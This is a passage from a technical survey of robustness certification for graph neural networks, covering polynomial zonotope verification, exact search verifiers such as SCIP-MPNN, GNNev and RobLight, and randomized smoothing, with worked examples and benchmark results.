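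Fractional edges are another source of slack, since the imaginary attacker can leave an edge at half weight. This adds no slack if each factor appears only to the first power, because the minimum then lies at a corner, where every edge is either present or absent. If a factor is squared, the minimum can lie at a fractional weight. Suppose a target with feature 1 has a single neighbour with feature −0.5, connected by an uncertain edge of weight $w$. In a purely linear network that adds each node's own value to its neighbour's without normalising, two rounds of messages give the target the value $1 - w + w^2$. With a bias of −0.9, the margin is 0.1 whether the edge is present or absent, but −0.15 at $w=0.5$. The certificate therefore fails although the prediction is robust. Splitting the range of $w$ does not help, because one piece always contains $w=0.5$.

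The method is therefore sound but not exact, and Liu and colleagues, whose own verifier is exact, classify it as approximate.

### Polynomial in edges, exponential in depth

The running time depends mainly on the number of generators. Multiplying two sets with $p$ and $q$ generators can produce about $pq$ of them. With $m$ uncertain edges, each of the three matrices in $\hat A$ has at most a constant multiple of $m$ generators, so $\hat A$ has on the order of $m^3$. Every round of message passing multiplies the node vectors by $\hat A$ again. After $k$ rounds, the number of generators is at most of order

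$$m^{3k}\,(p_x + N c),$$

where $p_x$ is the number of uncertain features, $N$ the number of nodes and $c$ the largest number of hidden units per node. Any ordinary layers at the end add a smaller term.

The bound is polynomial in the number of uncertain edges, $m$, for a fixed number of rounds, but exponential in the number of rounds. Doubling $m$ multiplies the bound by 64 with two rounds and by 512 with three. Ladner and colleagues say that GCNs usually have few rounds, because with many rounds the node vectors become too similar to tell apart. Even with three rounds, $m^9$ doesn't drop below the $2^m$ graphs of plain enumeration until $m$ reaches 52. For a dozen uncertain edges, the bound alone is therefore no reason to choose the method over enumeration, though in practice the method does much better than the bound.

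Order reduction limits the number of generators by enclosing the smallest ones in a box, which needs only one generator per dimension. The new set contains the old one, so the certificate stays sound, but the bound becomes looser, and later layers can no longer cancel the dependencies that the box has replaced. Ladner and colleagues tested a box with sides parallel to the axes and a box turned to fit the main directions of the set, both on finished output sets. When they cut the sets to 1.5 generators per dimension, the axis-parallel box enlarged them by less than 1% per dimension on average on the protein datasets Enzymes and Proteins, but it doubled them on Cora for a network with three rounds. The turned box caused no measurable growth on that Cora network but added 15% per dimension on Enzymes. Cuts this deep are unusual in practice, and the choice of box matters less with more generators.

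### Enzymes, Proteins and Cora

Ladner and colleagues implemented the method in CORA, a MATLAB toolbox unrelated to the Cora citation graph, and ran it on a laptop processor. Most of their networks had three rounds of message passing, 64 hidden units per node and tanh activations. They repeated each experiment on 50 sampled graphs, or 50 sampled nodes for Cora. On Enzymes and Proteins, every normalised feature could change by up to 0.001 in either direction. They chose this small radius because attacks were easy to find at larger ones. They kept Cora's features fixed because these are binary.

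The tests treated up to 5% of the edges as uncertain. The largest Enzymes graph has 186 edges, so 5% is about nine edges at most, and the 0.1% and 0.5% settings are less than one edge. In Cora, 5% is more than 500 edges, though many are far from any given target. All the uncertain edges came from the existing graph, so these tests cover deletions, although the same encoding works for added edges. As in Bojchevski and Günnemann's deletion tests, the attacker could not delete the edges of a spanning tree.

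The method certified almost all the Proteins graphs but fewer of the Enzymes graphs. In the preprint, Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024) suggested two reasons: Enzymes graphs are smaller and seem less robust to changed edges, and their nodes have fewer neighbours, which makes a straight line a worse fit for the inverse square root. The published version mentions only the difference in robustness. That is probably the better explanation, because in a later test on Enzymes, the error from the inverse square root had only a small effect in networks with three rounds. The number of classes may also matter, since the predicted class must outscore five others on Enzymes but only one on Proteins.

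The later test used ten networks with one to ten rounds. The last column of the table gives the output set's average growth per dimension due to the inverse square root.

| Rounds | Graphs certified | Average time | Growth per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 3 s | 3% |
| 2 | 94% | 16 s | 6% |
| 3 | 90% | 53 s | 13% |
| 5 | 74% | 185 s | 22% |
| 7 | 64% | 276 s | 55% |
| 10 | 54% | 399 s | 106% |

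Ladner and colleagues call the effect of this error modest, which is fair for three rounds. At ten rounds, however, the output set roughly doubles in each of six dimensions, making its volume about 76 times larger. Running time rose about sevenfold between three and ten rounds, much less than the theorem allows with an exponent that goes from 9 to 30, probably because of order reduction. The falling share of certified graphs is harder to interpret, because each depth needs a separately trained network and the deeper ones may be less robust. An attack search that tried up to 10,000 versions of each graph also showed that some graphs in the main experiments could not have been certified.

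Ladner and colleagues also compared the polynomial method with enumeration, which verifies every possible graph separately, with the features still uncertain. With nine uncertain edges, and therefore 512 graphs, the polynomial method took 96% less time, or about as long as verifying 20 graphs one by one. Enumeration is a weak baseline for speed because it checks every graph, but it avoids the slack that fractional edges introduce in the polynomial method.

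On Cora, the method had to include nodes up to $k+1$ steps from the target for a network with $k$ rounds. The extra step is needed because an edge's weight depends on the degrees of the nodes at both ends, and edges one step further out can change those degrees. On average, about half of the graph's 2,708 nodes fell within this distance. After each round, the method discards nodes that can no longer affect the target, which made it about seven times faster. Ladner and colleagues report high certification rates with both two and three rounds.

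### Named edges instead of a budget

Other certificates for changed edges usually let the attacker change any few edges out of many, and a polynomial zonotope is poorly suited to that question. In the three-neighbour example, the prediction withstands any two deletions. A user who doesn't know which two edges are at risk could name all three as uncertain. The margin would then be

$$1 + \frac{a_1+a_2+a_3}{2},$$

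with a minimum of −0.5, because the attacker could delete all three edges. The certificate would fail. Running the method separately for each pair of edges would prove the prediction robust to two deletions, but the number of sets to check quickly gets out of hand with more edges and a larger budget.

Ladner and colleagues point out that one factor can control several edges. If two edges have weights $(1-a)/2$ and $(1+a)/2$, one is present and the other absent when $a$ is $-1$ or $1$. They say budgets can be modelled similarly, but in their experiments the edges vary independently. It isn't obvious how to encode a limit such as five changes out of 100 without adding a lot of slack. The exact solver in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* also starts from a graph with unknown edges, but it limits how many of them may differ from the original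 graph.

The results on Enzymes give little evidence about whether the polynomial zonotope method is better than the one by Jin and colleagues, who gave the attacker a budget but kept the features fixed and worked mainly with one round of message passing. Listing the connections that may change makes most sense when the user knows which ones are doubtful, as with power lines in one damaged district.

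### Later work

Version 2026 of the CORA toolbox, released in October 2025, added verification of graph neural networks (CORA, 2025). Another toolbox, NNV, uses star sets, which are like ordinary zonotopes except that their factors may also have to satisfy linear constraints. NNV's *Graph Neural Network Reachability* describes GraphStar, a version for graphs that covers uncertain features on both nodes and edges. An uncertain edge feature, such as a measurement on a power line, is a different problem from an edge that may be missing. The worked example in NNV's *Graph Neural Networks* gives each node feature its own lower and upper limit and computes a set of possible predictions for every node.

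*Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) also uses the exact multiplication of uncertain matrices, but outside graphs. It applies the technique to networks built as analog circuits, where small manufacturing differences change the weights. Each weight is written as a polynomial in two physical parameters shared by all the weights, plus a third factor for the remaining variation. For a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, the analysis took about 3 seconds per input, compared with 23 hours of circuit simulation. The network classified 93% of the test images correctly under ideal conditions, but the method could verify only 28% when the sets covered about 99% of the expected variation. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues attribute such losses to the size of the manufacturing variations, not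 to a limit of the verification method.

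## Exact verification by search

A relaxation can fail to certify a robust prediction. An exact verifier searches until it finds an attack or rules out every graph the attacker could produce. The search still relies heavily on relaxations, because one good bound can rule out thousands of graphs at once. SCIP-MPNN, GNNev and RobLight are exact verifiers for message-passing networks under attacks that change edges.

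### Why the problem is hard

The search can take a very long time, and in general this probably cannot be avoided. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* supports this with a proof based on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Subset sum is NP-complete. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but no known method finds one quickly for every list.

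The list 3, 5, 9 and the total 12 can be turned into a robustness problem with a target node that has four incoming neighbours, whose features are 3, 5, 9 and −12. Let $s$ be the sum of the features of the neighbours whose edges remain. The network's first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, and its second layer adds them to get $|s|$. One class has the score $|s|$ and the other always has 0.5. With all four edges present, $s = 5$, so the first class wins.

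The attacker may delete up to three edges, which rules out the trivial attack of deleting them all. Since $s$ is a whole number, the prediction changes only if $s$ is exactly 0. The attacker therefore has to keep −12 together with numbers that add up to 12, and can do so by deleting the edge from 5. The same construction works for any list, so a fast and exact robustness checker would also solve subset sum quickly.

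Deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether a network is robust is coNP-complete. In practice, an attack is short evidence that anyone can check by running the network once, but nobody knows of an equally short proof of robustness that works in every case.

This proof uses the same two-layer network for every list, so the problem is hard even for a small network. The proof for mean aggregation also uses one fixed network, but the one for max needs a network that grows with the list. A small budget does make the problem easier, since with 100 fragile edges and at most two changes there are only 5,051 graphs to check.

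Verification is harder still when the question is not limited to small changes to one graph. Sälzer et al. (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks Is PSPACE-Complete*, studied networks that store numbers with a fixed number of digits. Chernobrovkin, Troquard and colleagues (2026) showed that if each layer of such a network can also read a summary of the whole graph, verification is complete for NEXPTIME or its complement, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

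### Edges as whole-number variables

Hojny and colleagues write the margin problem as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. In SCIP-MPNN, each edge that may change has a variable $A$, which is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent. Mixed-integer programs can also give exact certificates against corrupted training labels.

A message $x$ that crosses the edge contributes the product $Ax$, which is not linear. The program therefore uses a new variable $w$ for the product. If $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the constraints are

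$$lA \le w \le uA, \qquad x-u(1-A) \le w \le x-l(1-A).$$

When $A=0$, the first pair forces $w$ to be 0. When $A=1$, the second pair forces $w$ to equal $x$. Each ReLU gets an on-off variable $\sigma$ in much the same way. For an input $x$ between $R$ and $S$, its output $h$ satisfies

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge x, \qquad h \le x-R(1-\sigma), \qquad h \le S\sigma.$$

The solver first lets all these variables take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For a ReLU, this gives the same triangle used in the dual bounds. If the lowest margin in the linear program is positive, the prediction is robust. Otherwise the solver uses branch and bound, trying 0 and 1 for one fractional variable at a time. The search must end because each variable has only two possible values. Hojny and colleagues stop it as soon as the overall lower bound is above zero or the solver finds a graph with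 a negative margin.

The bounds $l$ and $u$ don't change the answer, but they greatly affect how much the solver has to search. Suppose a message is 1 and the solver has set its edge to one half. With the exact bounds $l=u=1$, $w$ must be 0.5. With the loose bounds $l=0$ and $u=10$, $w$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the linear program gives a worse bound and the solver has to split more often.

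The three-neighbour example needs no splitting. The messages are known exactly and neither ReLU input can be negative, so the first linear program gives the true worst-case margin, which is 0.5 for two deletions and −0.5 for three. Interval bounds gave only −1.5 for two deletions.

### Tighter bounds do not always save time

The simplest version of SCIP-MPNN computes its bounds without using the budget. "Static" tightening computes the budget-aware interval bounds once, before the search. Hojny and colleagues also tried recomputing the bounds during the search, using the edges the solver has already decided and the remaining budget.

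In their six-node toy example, with a budget of three changes, static tightening gives a node the range −4 to 9. Suppose the search has deleted one edge, added another and fixed two more in their original state. One change is left and only two edges are undecided, so the range shrinks to between −1 and 4. The solver receives the new bounds as extra constraints that apply only in that part of the search.

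They tested these versions on whole graphs with a time limit of two hours, using three-layer networks with sum aggregation and 16 hidden units per node. The global budgets were 1% to 10% of the number of edges, and the local budgets followed the restrictive rule of Jin and colleagues, with $s=2$. Each test considered only one rival class. The table gives the average time in seconds.

| Test | Solver | Budget ignored | Static tightening | Tightening during search |
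|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES, all | SCIP | 606 | 231 | 246 |
| MUTAG, all | SCIP | 680 | 196 | 208 |
| MUTAG, robust only | SCIP | 798 | 336 | 238 |
| MUTAG, all | Gurobi | 35 | 60 | – |

Static tightening helped SCIP a great deal and also let it finish 266 more tasks across the two datasets. Recomputing the bounds during the search was slightly slower on average, but it helped on the 44 robust MUTAG cases. Gurobi, a faster commercial solver, took longer on MUTAG with the tighter bounds. Most MUTAG cases are not robust, so the solver has to find an attack and gains little from a better lower bound.

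Hojny and colleagues also tried tightening the bounds by solving a separate linear program for every bound on every variable. On the 44 robust MUTAG cases, computing these bounds took 6,045 seconds on average, and the search afterwards took 332 seconds, compared with 336 for static tightening. The static ranges were only about 7% wider in the first layer and 57% wider in the third, so there was little left to gain.

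For node classification with two layers and deletions only, tightening the bounds was unnecessary. SCIP solved every node of Cora in 0.10 seconds on average with the simplest bounds, 0.17 with static tightening and 0.46 with tightening during the search. Whole graphs are much harder to verify against stronger attackers. When the local budget parameter $s$ rose from 2 to 4 on ENZYMES, SCIP with static tightening finished only 4,012 of 5,901 tasks within two hours.

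### Adding layers backwards

GNNev, the verifier by Liu and colleagues, also uses mixed-integer programming, but gives the solver the network in stages, starting at the output and working backwards.

For a three-layer network, GNNev first includes only the constraints for the last layer. The target's scores depend on the layer-two values of the target and its neighbours, and the solver may choose any values for these within their interval bounds. If no choice gives another class the highest score, the prediction is robust, because the real values lie within the same bounds. Otherwise GNNev adds the constraints for layer two and solves again, then does the same for layer one if needed. A solution counts as an attack only when the constraints for all three layers are included.

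Between rounds, the solver keeps the useful constraints it has derived, which remain valid because adding a layer can only remove solutions. Stopping early saves the most work in node classification, where each further layer usually brings in many more nodes. In graph classification, every layer already contains every node, so the saving is smaller.

GNNev was the first exact verifier for max and mean aggregation. For mean aggregation, the mean times the number of neighbours must equal the sum of the messages, and both factors are unknown. For max, GNNev uses Gurobi's built-in constraint, and it slowed down at budgets of five or more. GNNev can also handle changed features and edges together, although Liu and colleagues tested them separately. On the fraud datasets with mean aggregation, changing a single feature could alter up to 75.8% of the predictions.

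GNNev was faster than the Gurobi versions of SCIP-MPNN on the vast majority of nodes in Cora and CiteSeer, in tests on three-layer networks with sum aggregation, a budget of two deletions and a 300-second time limit. It also solved five CiteSeer tasks that SCIP-MPNN could not finish. The gap was smaller on ENZYMES, where GNNev was faster on 54.8% of the tasks that at least one of them could solve, and 6.1% were tasks that only GNNev finished.

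### Searching without a general solver

RobLight does without a mixed-integer solver and searches over the edges directly. At any point in the search, each fragile edge is present, absent or undecided. RobLight applies two quick tests:

- **Attack test:** Put all undecided edges back in their original state and run the network. If the prediction has changed, this graph is an attack.
- **Robustness test:** Compute interval bounds for the scores. If the predicted class's lower bound is at least as high as every rival's upper bound, no graph in this part of the search can change the prediction.

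*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* prints the second test with the classes reversed. As printed, the test would identify a prediction that every remaining graph changes. The version above proves robustness and, unlike GNNev, counts ties as robust.

If neither test is conclusive, RobLight picks an undecided edge and tries both options, starting with the one that differs from the original graph. That option uses some of the budget, leaving fewer graphs to search. The table traces the search on the three-neighbour example with a budget of two deletions, where $n$ is the number of remaining edges and "?" marks an undecided edge. The attack test runs at every step and never finds a changed prediction.

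| Step | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Possible $n$ | Lowest predicted score | Highest rival score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ? | ? | ? | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3.5 | Split |
| 2 | Deleted | ? | ? | 1 to 2 | 2 | 2.5 | Split |
| 3 | Deleted | Deleted | ? | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Robust |
| 4 | Deleted | Kept | ? | 1 to 2 | 2 | 2.5 | Split |
| 5 | Deleted | Kept | Deleted | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Robust |
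| 6 | Deleted | Kept | Kept | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | Robust |
| 7 | Kept | ? | ? | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3.5 | Split |
| 8 | Kept | Deleted | ? | 1 to 2 | 2 | 2.5 | Split |
| 9 | Kept | Deleted | Deleted | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Robust |
| 10 | Kept | Deleted | Kept | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | Robust |
| 11 | Kept | Kept | ? | 2 to 3 | 4 | 3.5 | Robust |

In step 3 the budget has run out, so the third edge has to stay. Every branch ends in "robust", which proves that the prediction withstands any two deletions. The search took 11 steps, although only seven graphs lie within the budget, so checking them all would have been quicker in this tiny example. The method becomes worthwhile on larger graphs, where one successful robustness test can replace a huge number of separate checks.

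With a budget of three, the search is shorter. RobLight deletes edge 1, then edge 2, then edge 3. The bounds are inconclusive throughout, but in the fourth step the attack test runs the network with no edges. The predicted class scores 0 and its rival 0.5, so RobLight has found an attack and stops.

RobLight gets much of its speed from small savings at each step. Changing one edge affects only the nodes that its messages can reach, so RobLight stores all other values and reuses them. It also decides the edges closest to the target first. On four-layer Cora networks with sum aggregation and a budget of 10, the full version took an average of 0.002 seconds on the nodes that every version could solve. The average rose to 0.007 seconds without the stored values, 0.048 seconds without the rule for choosing edges, and 5.1 seconds with all the optimisations switched off.

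The search is still exponential. In the same test, the average number of steps for $|F|$ fragile edges was about $2^{0.29(|F|+1)}$. With 40 fragile edges, that is around 3,800 steps, compared with 2.2 trillion for a complete search. Every ten additional edges would multiply the number of steps by about seven.

### Four layers on Cora

The largest comparison of the three tools uses four-layer networks with 32 hidden units per node. The attacker can only delete edges, with a budget of 1, 2, 5 or 10, so Cora's 2,708 nodes give 10,832 tasks. Each task ran on a single thread for at most 300 seconds. SCIP-MPNN checks only weak robustness, which means robustness against one chosen rival class, while the other two tools can also check full robustness against every rival. These are the results for sum aggregation:

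| Tool | Weak: solved | Weak: average time | Full: solved | Full: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobLight | 10,812 | 0.36 s | 10,826 | 0.22 s |
| SCIP-MPNN | 8,912 | 53.6 s | – | – |
| GNNev | 7,509 | 27.1 s | 8,122 | 23.3 s |

The average runtimes include only solved tasks, so GNNev looks about twice as fast as SCIP-MPNN even though it solved 1,403 fewer. Verification also gets harder as the attacker's budget grows. SCIP-MPNN finished all but nine nodes when the attacker could delete one edge, but only 1,716 of 2,708 when it could delete ten. RobLight finished every node at budgets up to five and missed 20 at a budget of ten.

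The comparison somewhat overstates RobLight's lead over SCIP-MPNN because it ran SCIP-MPNN on the open-source solver SCIP. In tests by Hojny and colleagues on ENZYMES, Gurobi took about a third as long as SCIP, so a faster solver would narrow the gap but not close it. The order of GNNev and SCIP-MPNN is less certain. SCIP-MPNN solved more instances in this comparison, but GNNev did better on Cora in its own tests, which used three-layer networks and ran both tools on Gurobi.

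RobLight and GNNev both solved more tasks when they had to consider every rival. More rivals give the attacker more ways to succeed, so many of these searches end early by finding an attack. RobLight benefits especially because its attack test needs only one run of the network.

### Exact radii

RobLight can also find the largest number of deletions that a prediction withstands. It starts with a large budget and searches for an attack. Whenever it finds one, it lowers the budget by one and continues, until it can prove that no attack remains. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* reports the first exact radii of this kind that its authors know of, again for four-layer networks but with a limit of 600 seconds. For Cora, the number of nodes at each radius was:

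| Aggregation | Radius 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more | Robust to any deletions | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 580 | 349 | 172 | 94 | 49 | 1,447 | 17 |
| Max | 529 | 330 | 178 | 82 | 51 | 1,520 | 18 |
| Mean | 535 | 356 | 212 | 97 | 84 | 1,422 | 2 |

More than half of the predictions stay the same no matter which edges are deleted, while about a fifth can be changed by deleting a single edge. About a quarter lie in between, mostly with a radius of 1 or 2. Larger radii are rare partly because the average node has only two incoming edges, so an attacker often has few edges to delete. Across the five graphs tested, the largest finite radius was 11, for one node of the Wisconsin graph.

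Liu and colleagues concluded from their own tests that networks with mean aggregation were more vulnerable than the others, but these radii don't show a clear difference on Cora. The mean network has the fewest nodes that withstand any deletions, but fewer of its nodes fail after one deletion than in the sum network.

### Numerical errors

The three algorithms are exact in theory, but their implementations use rounded numbers. Mixed-integer solvers also accept small violations of their constraints, and loose bounds can magnify these violations. For example, if a solver treats an edge variable of 0.000001 as zero and the upper bound on the message is 1,000, the constraint $w \le uA$ still allows a message of 0.001 along an edge that is supposed to be absent. The verifier could then return the wrong result for a prediction with a tiny margin.

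Hojny and colleagues had a more serious problem with Gurobi, which reported that several of their problems were infeasible (had no solution) although SCIP had found one. Gurobi's developers fixed the bug, but there was no time to repeat all the experiments, so Hojny and colleagues loosened one of the ReLU constraints by $10^{-11}$. This removed the false infeasibility reports, but Gurobi then often returned solutions that violated other constraints by more than the permitted $10^{-6}$.

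They left out every case on which the solvers gave inconsistent answers. In the tests with $s=2$, this removed 85 of 6,000 cases on ENZYMES and 291 of 1,880 (15%) on MUTAG. This is reasonable for comparing running times, but it means that their tables don't show how often a user would get a wrong answer. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* cites the same bug as the reason for not running SCIP-MPNN with Gurobi.

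The danger of a false "infeasible" depends on how the verifier poses the problem. SCIP-MPNN minimises the margin over all allowed graphs, which always include the original, so "infeasible" is plainly an error. GNNev searches for a graph on which a rival class wins or ties and treats "infeasible" as proof of robustness, so a false "infeasible" produces a false certificate. Liu and colleagues used a later version of Gurobi, so this bug may not affect their results.

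The verifiers' results also differ in the comparison on four-layer networks. With one deletion and weak robustness, RobLight and SCIP-MPNN both finished all 183 nodes of the Cornell graph, but RobLight counted 137 as robust and SCIP-MPNN 143. On Cora, SCIP-MPNN counted 2,541 robust nodes, 27 more than RobLight, which had finished every node. GNNev found as many fragile nodes as RobLight on both graphs. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* does not explain the discrepancy. Since SCIP-MPNN counted more robust nodes on both graphs, the cause looks more like a systematic difference in how it formulates the problem than like rounding errors. Running the network on RobLight's attacks for the disputed nodes would show which verifier is correct.

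A verdict of "not robust" is easy to trust because the user can test the attack, but a verdict of "robust" depends on the solver's arithmetic. No one has quantified the risk of error in that verdict, whereas smoothing certificates come with a stated risk of error.

It would help to have a record of the proof that a separate program could check. Liu and colleagues say that mixed-integer methods permit such records and that RobLight cannot produce them. This seems to be a limit of the current program more than of the method. RobLight's search tree could serve as the record, and a reader can check all 11 rows of the table above by hand. A second program could check a larger tree, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up to keep the bounds valid.

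### One rival class and a chosen set of edges

Even when their answers are exact, SCIP-MPNN and the weak tests of the other tools consider only one rival class. They pick the class whose number follows that of the predicted class, regardless of which rival is the most dangerous. On Cora with a budget of ten, RobLight found 2,124 nodes weakly robust but only 1,451 fully robust. Roughly a quarter of all nodes therefore pass the weak test although an attacker could push them into some other class. A full certificate from SCIP-MPNN would require one run for each of the six rival classes.

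The set of fragile edges similarly limits what the answer covers. For example, the four-layer tests on Cora allow no added edges. Making every ordered pair of nodes fragile would give more than seven million candidate edges.

Exact search is more manageable on small graphs. On ENZYMES, where graphs average 33 nodes, RobLight let the attacker add or delete an edge between any two nodes, with global budgets of up to five. With four-layer networks again, it solved 3,385 of 3,600 weak robustness tasks within 600 seconds each, compared with 672 for SCIP-MPNN. But many of the graphs searched could never occur. Liu and colleagues point out that on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, adding or deleting an edge can easily produce an invalid structure. A prediction may therefore fail the test only because of a molecule that cannot exist.

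## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any GNN because the certifier only runs the network on randomly altered copies of the graph and tallies its predictions. Each exact verifier, by contrast, supports only a few architectures because it has to encode every operation in the network. Bojchevski and colleagues were the first to apply randomized smoothing to GNNs.

### A vote over noisy graphs

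Let $f$ be the base classifier and let $\phi(G)$ be a random version of the graph $G$. The smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give on a random version:

$$g(G) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(\phi(G)) = c\big).$$

In the three-neighbour example, suppose the noise deletes each edge independently with probability $p$ and never adds one. The base network gives the predicted class if at least one edge survives. If the attacker leaves $n$ edges, this happens with probability $1-p^n$.

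| Edges deleted by the attacker | Probability of the class, $p=0.4$ | Probability of the class, $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.936 | 0.784 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

There are only two classes, so the smoothed prediction changes when the probability drops below one half. At $p=0.4$ the smoothed classifier withstands two deletions, like the base network. At $p=0.6$ it withstands only one, because the noise usually deletes the last remaining edge.

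There is no known formula for these probabilities for a real GNN. The certifier can estimate the first row by running the network on noisy copies of the clean graph, but there are too many possible attacked graphs to do the same for each, so it has to infer the other rows from the first.

### The worst network with the same votes

Suppose the attacker deletes $r$ edges. The noisy copies of the clean graph fall into two groups. In the first group, the noise deletes all $r$ of those edges, which happens with probability $p^r$. These are exactly the graphs that noise can produce from the attacked graph, and they occur in the same proportions. In the second group, at least one of the $r$ edges survives, so noise cannot produce these graphs from the attacked graph.

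Let $P$ be the probability of the predicted class on the clean graph. The certifier doesn't know which noisy graphs its votes came from, so it assumes the worst: as many as possible came from graphs that the attack makes impossible. Those graphs can account for at most $1-p^r$ of the total. The remaining $P-(1-p^r)$ must come from the other group, which makes up everything that can occur after the attack. The class therefore keeps a probability of at least

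$$\frac{P-(1-p^r)}{p^r}.$$

This is above one half exactly when

$$P > 1-\frac{p^r}{2}.$$

At $p=0.4$, the required probabilities for one, two and three deletions are 0.8, 0.92 and 0.968. The example has $P=0.936$, so its certified radius is 2. At $p=0.6$, the required probabilities fall to 0.7, 0.82 and 0.892, but $P$ falls to 0.784, so the radius is only 1. Stronger noise lowers the required probabilities but also makes the votes less clear, and which effect is larger depends on the network.

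Both certified radii equal the true radii of the smoothed classifiers because the three-neighbour network is the worst case assumed in the argument. It returns the predicted class whenever any of the deleted edges survives. For two deletions at $p=0.4$, the bound is $(0.936-0.84)/0.16=0.6$, which equals the exact value in the table.

Noise that both adds and deletes edges produces more than two groups. For each possible noisy graph $Z$, the certifier needs the likelihood ratio

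$$\frac{\Pr(\phi(G)=Z)}{\Pr(\phi(\tilde G)=Z)},$$

where $\tilde G$ is the attacked graph. A high ratio means that $Z$ is much more likely before the attack than after it. The worst base classifier gives the predicted class to the graphs with the highest ratios first, and continues down the list until their total probability on the clean side reaches $P$. Adding up the probabilities of the same graphs on the attacked side gives the lower bound.

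The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, implies that no classifier can do worse. Suppose another classifier has the same $P$ but moves some of its votes from graphs with high ratios to graphs with lower ones. Each unit of clean probability it moves then corresponds to more probability under the attack, so the class would be more probable after the attack.

### Keeping sparse graphs sparse

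The simplest noise flips every entry of the graph's adjacency matrix with the same probability, which is a poor choice for most real graphs because they have so few edges. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that a flip probability of 0.01 would give each node in Cora-ML about 28 random neighbours, while the average node has six real ones. With a much smaller probability, the method would certify almost nothing.

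They solved this by using separate rates, $p_-$ for turning a 1 into a 0 and $p_+$ for turning a 0 into a 1. The same scheme works for edges, binary features or both. A paper in Cora-ML has about 50 of the 2,879 possible words. With $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$, the noise removes about 30 of them and adds about 28 false ones. Across the rates they tried for features, accuracy on the clean graph still varied by at most 2%.

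Bojchevski and colleagues also found a way of grouping the noisy graphs that keeps the calculation small, whether or not the two rates differ. If the attacker adds $r_a$ entries and deletes $r_d$, then only those $r_a+r_d$ entries affect the likelihood ratio, since the noise treats all the others alike before and after the attack. If the noise flips $q$ of them in the clean graph, the ratio is

$$s^{\,q-r_d}\;t^{\,q-r_a}, \qquad \text{where } s=\frac{p_+}{1-p_-} \text{ and } t=\frac{p_-}{1-p_+}.$$

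All noisy graphs with the same $q$ therefore belong in one group, so there are $r_a+r_d+1$ groups whatever the size of the graph. The ratio falls steadily as $q$ rises, provided $p_-+p_+<1$, so the certifier doesn't need to sort the groups. An earlier method, which used a single flip probability, could need a number of groups proportional to the fourth power of the number of nodes. Bojchevski and colleagues matched that method's certified accuracies on ImageNet images, also with a single flip probability, and their calculation took 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days. Neither time includes running the base classifier on the samples.

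For $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$ and two classes, the rule gives these minimum values of $P$:

| Changes by the attacker | Deletions only | Additions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.697 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.816 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.990 |

Additions are harder to certify because the noise rarely adds anything. Adding a word lets the noise produce many graphs that were very unlikely before, and the worst-case base classifier may misclassify all of them. Random deletion helps somewhat because it often removes the added word.

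The average certified radii for a GCN show the same pattern when features are changed. For each node, Bojchevski and colleagues found the largest number of deletions the method could certify without additions, and the largest number of additions it could certify without deletions.

| Noise | Average radius, deletions | Average radius, additions |
|---|---|---|
| $p_-=p_+=0.1$ | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_-=0.6$, $p_+=0.01$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
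| $p_-=0.8$, $p_+=0.01$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_-=0.8$, $p_+=0$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The first row uses 0.1 because it was the largest value of $p_+$ that left the accuracy reasonable. The second row does better in both columns, which is strong evidence for using separate rates. The last row is best for deletions, but no prediction in it can have a radius above 3 for additions. With $p_+=0$, the noise never adds a word to the clean graph, so the bound counts only the noisy graphs in which the noise has removed all $r$ added words. This happens with probability $0.8^r$, which drops below one half at $r=4$.

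Edges were harder to certify than features, and added edges were the hardest. A node with six neighbours can easily change class when an attacker connects it to a few nodes of another class. The noise rates also made added edges harder to certify. In a test that allowed changes to both edges and features, Bojchevski and colleagues added edges at a rate of 0.00002 and deleted them at a rate of 0.4. With two classes, certifying even one added edge at these rates requires $P$ to exceed 0.99998, which means fewer than 17 votes in a million for the other class. When the noise only deleted edges, the certified ratio for deletions improved considerably. They argue that certifying deletions is more useful in practice because, as Zügner and Günnemann also argue, an attacker may already have added edges to the graph.

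Of three architectures, a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was the most robust to changed features, while a fast approximation of the PageRank-based PPNP was the most robust to changed edges. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the models was really robust, especially to changed edges.

### No better bound without looking inside

The condition $P>1/2$ after the attack is stricter than necessary when there are more than two classes. A class with 45% of the votes still wins if no rival has more than 30%. A better certificate therefore uses a lower bound $p_A$ on the predicted class and an upper bound $p_B$ on the strongest rival. It gives the predicted class the worst possible votes, as before, and gives the rival the best possible ones. With deletion noise, the rival's probability can rise to at most $p_B/p^r$, and the condition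 becomes

$$p_A-p_B > 1-p^r.$$

If $p_B=1-p_A$, this is the earlier condition.

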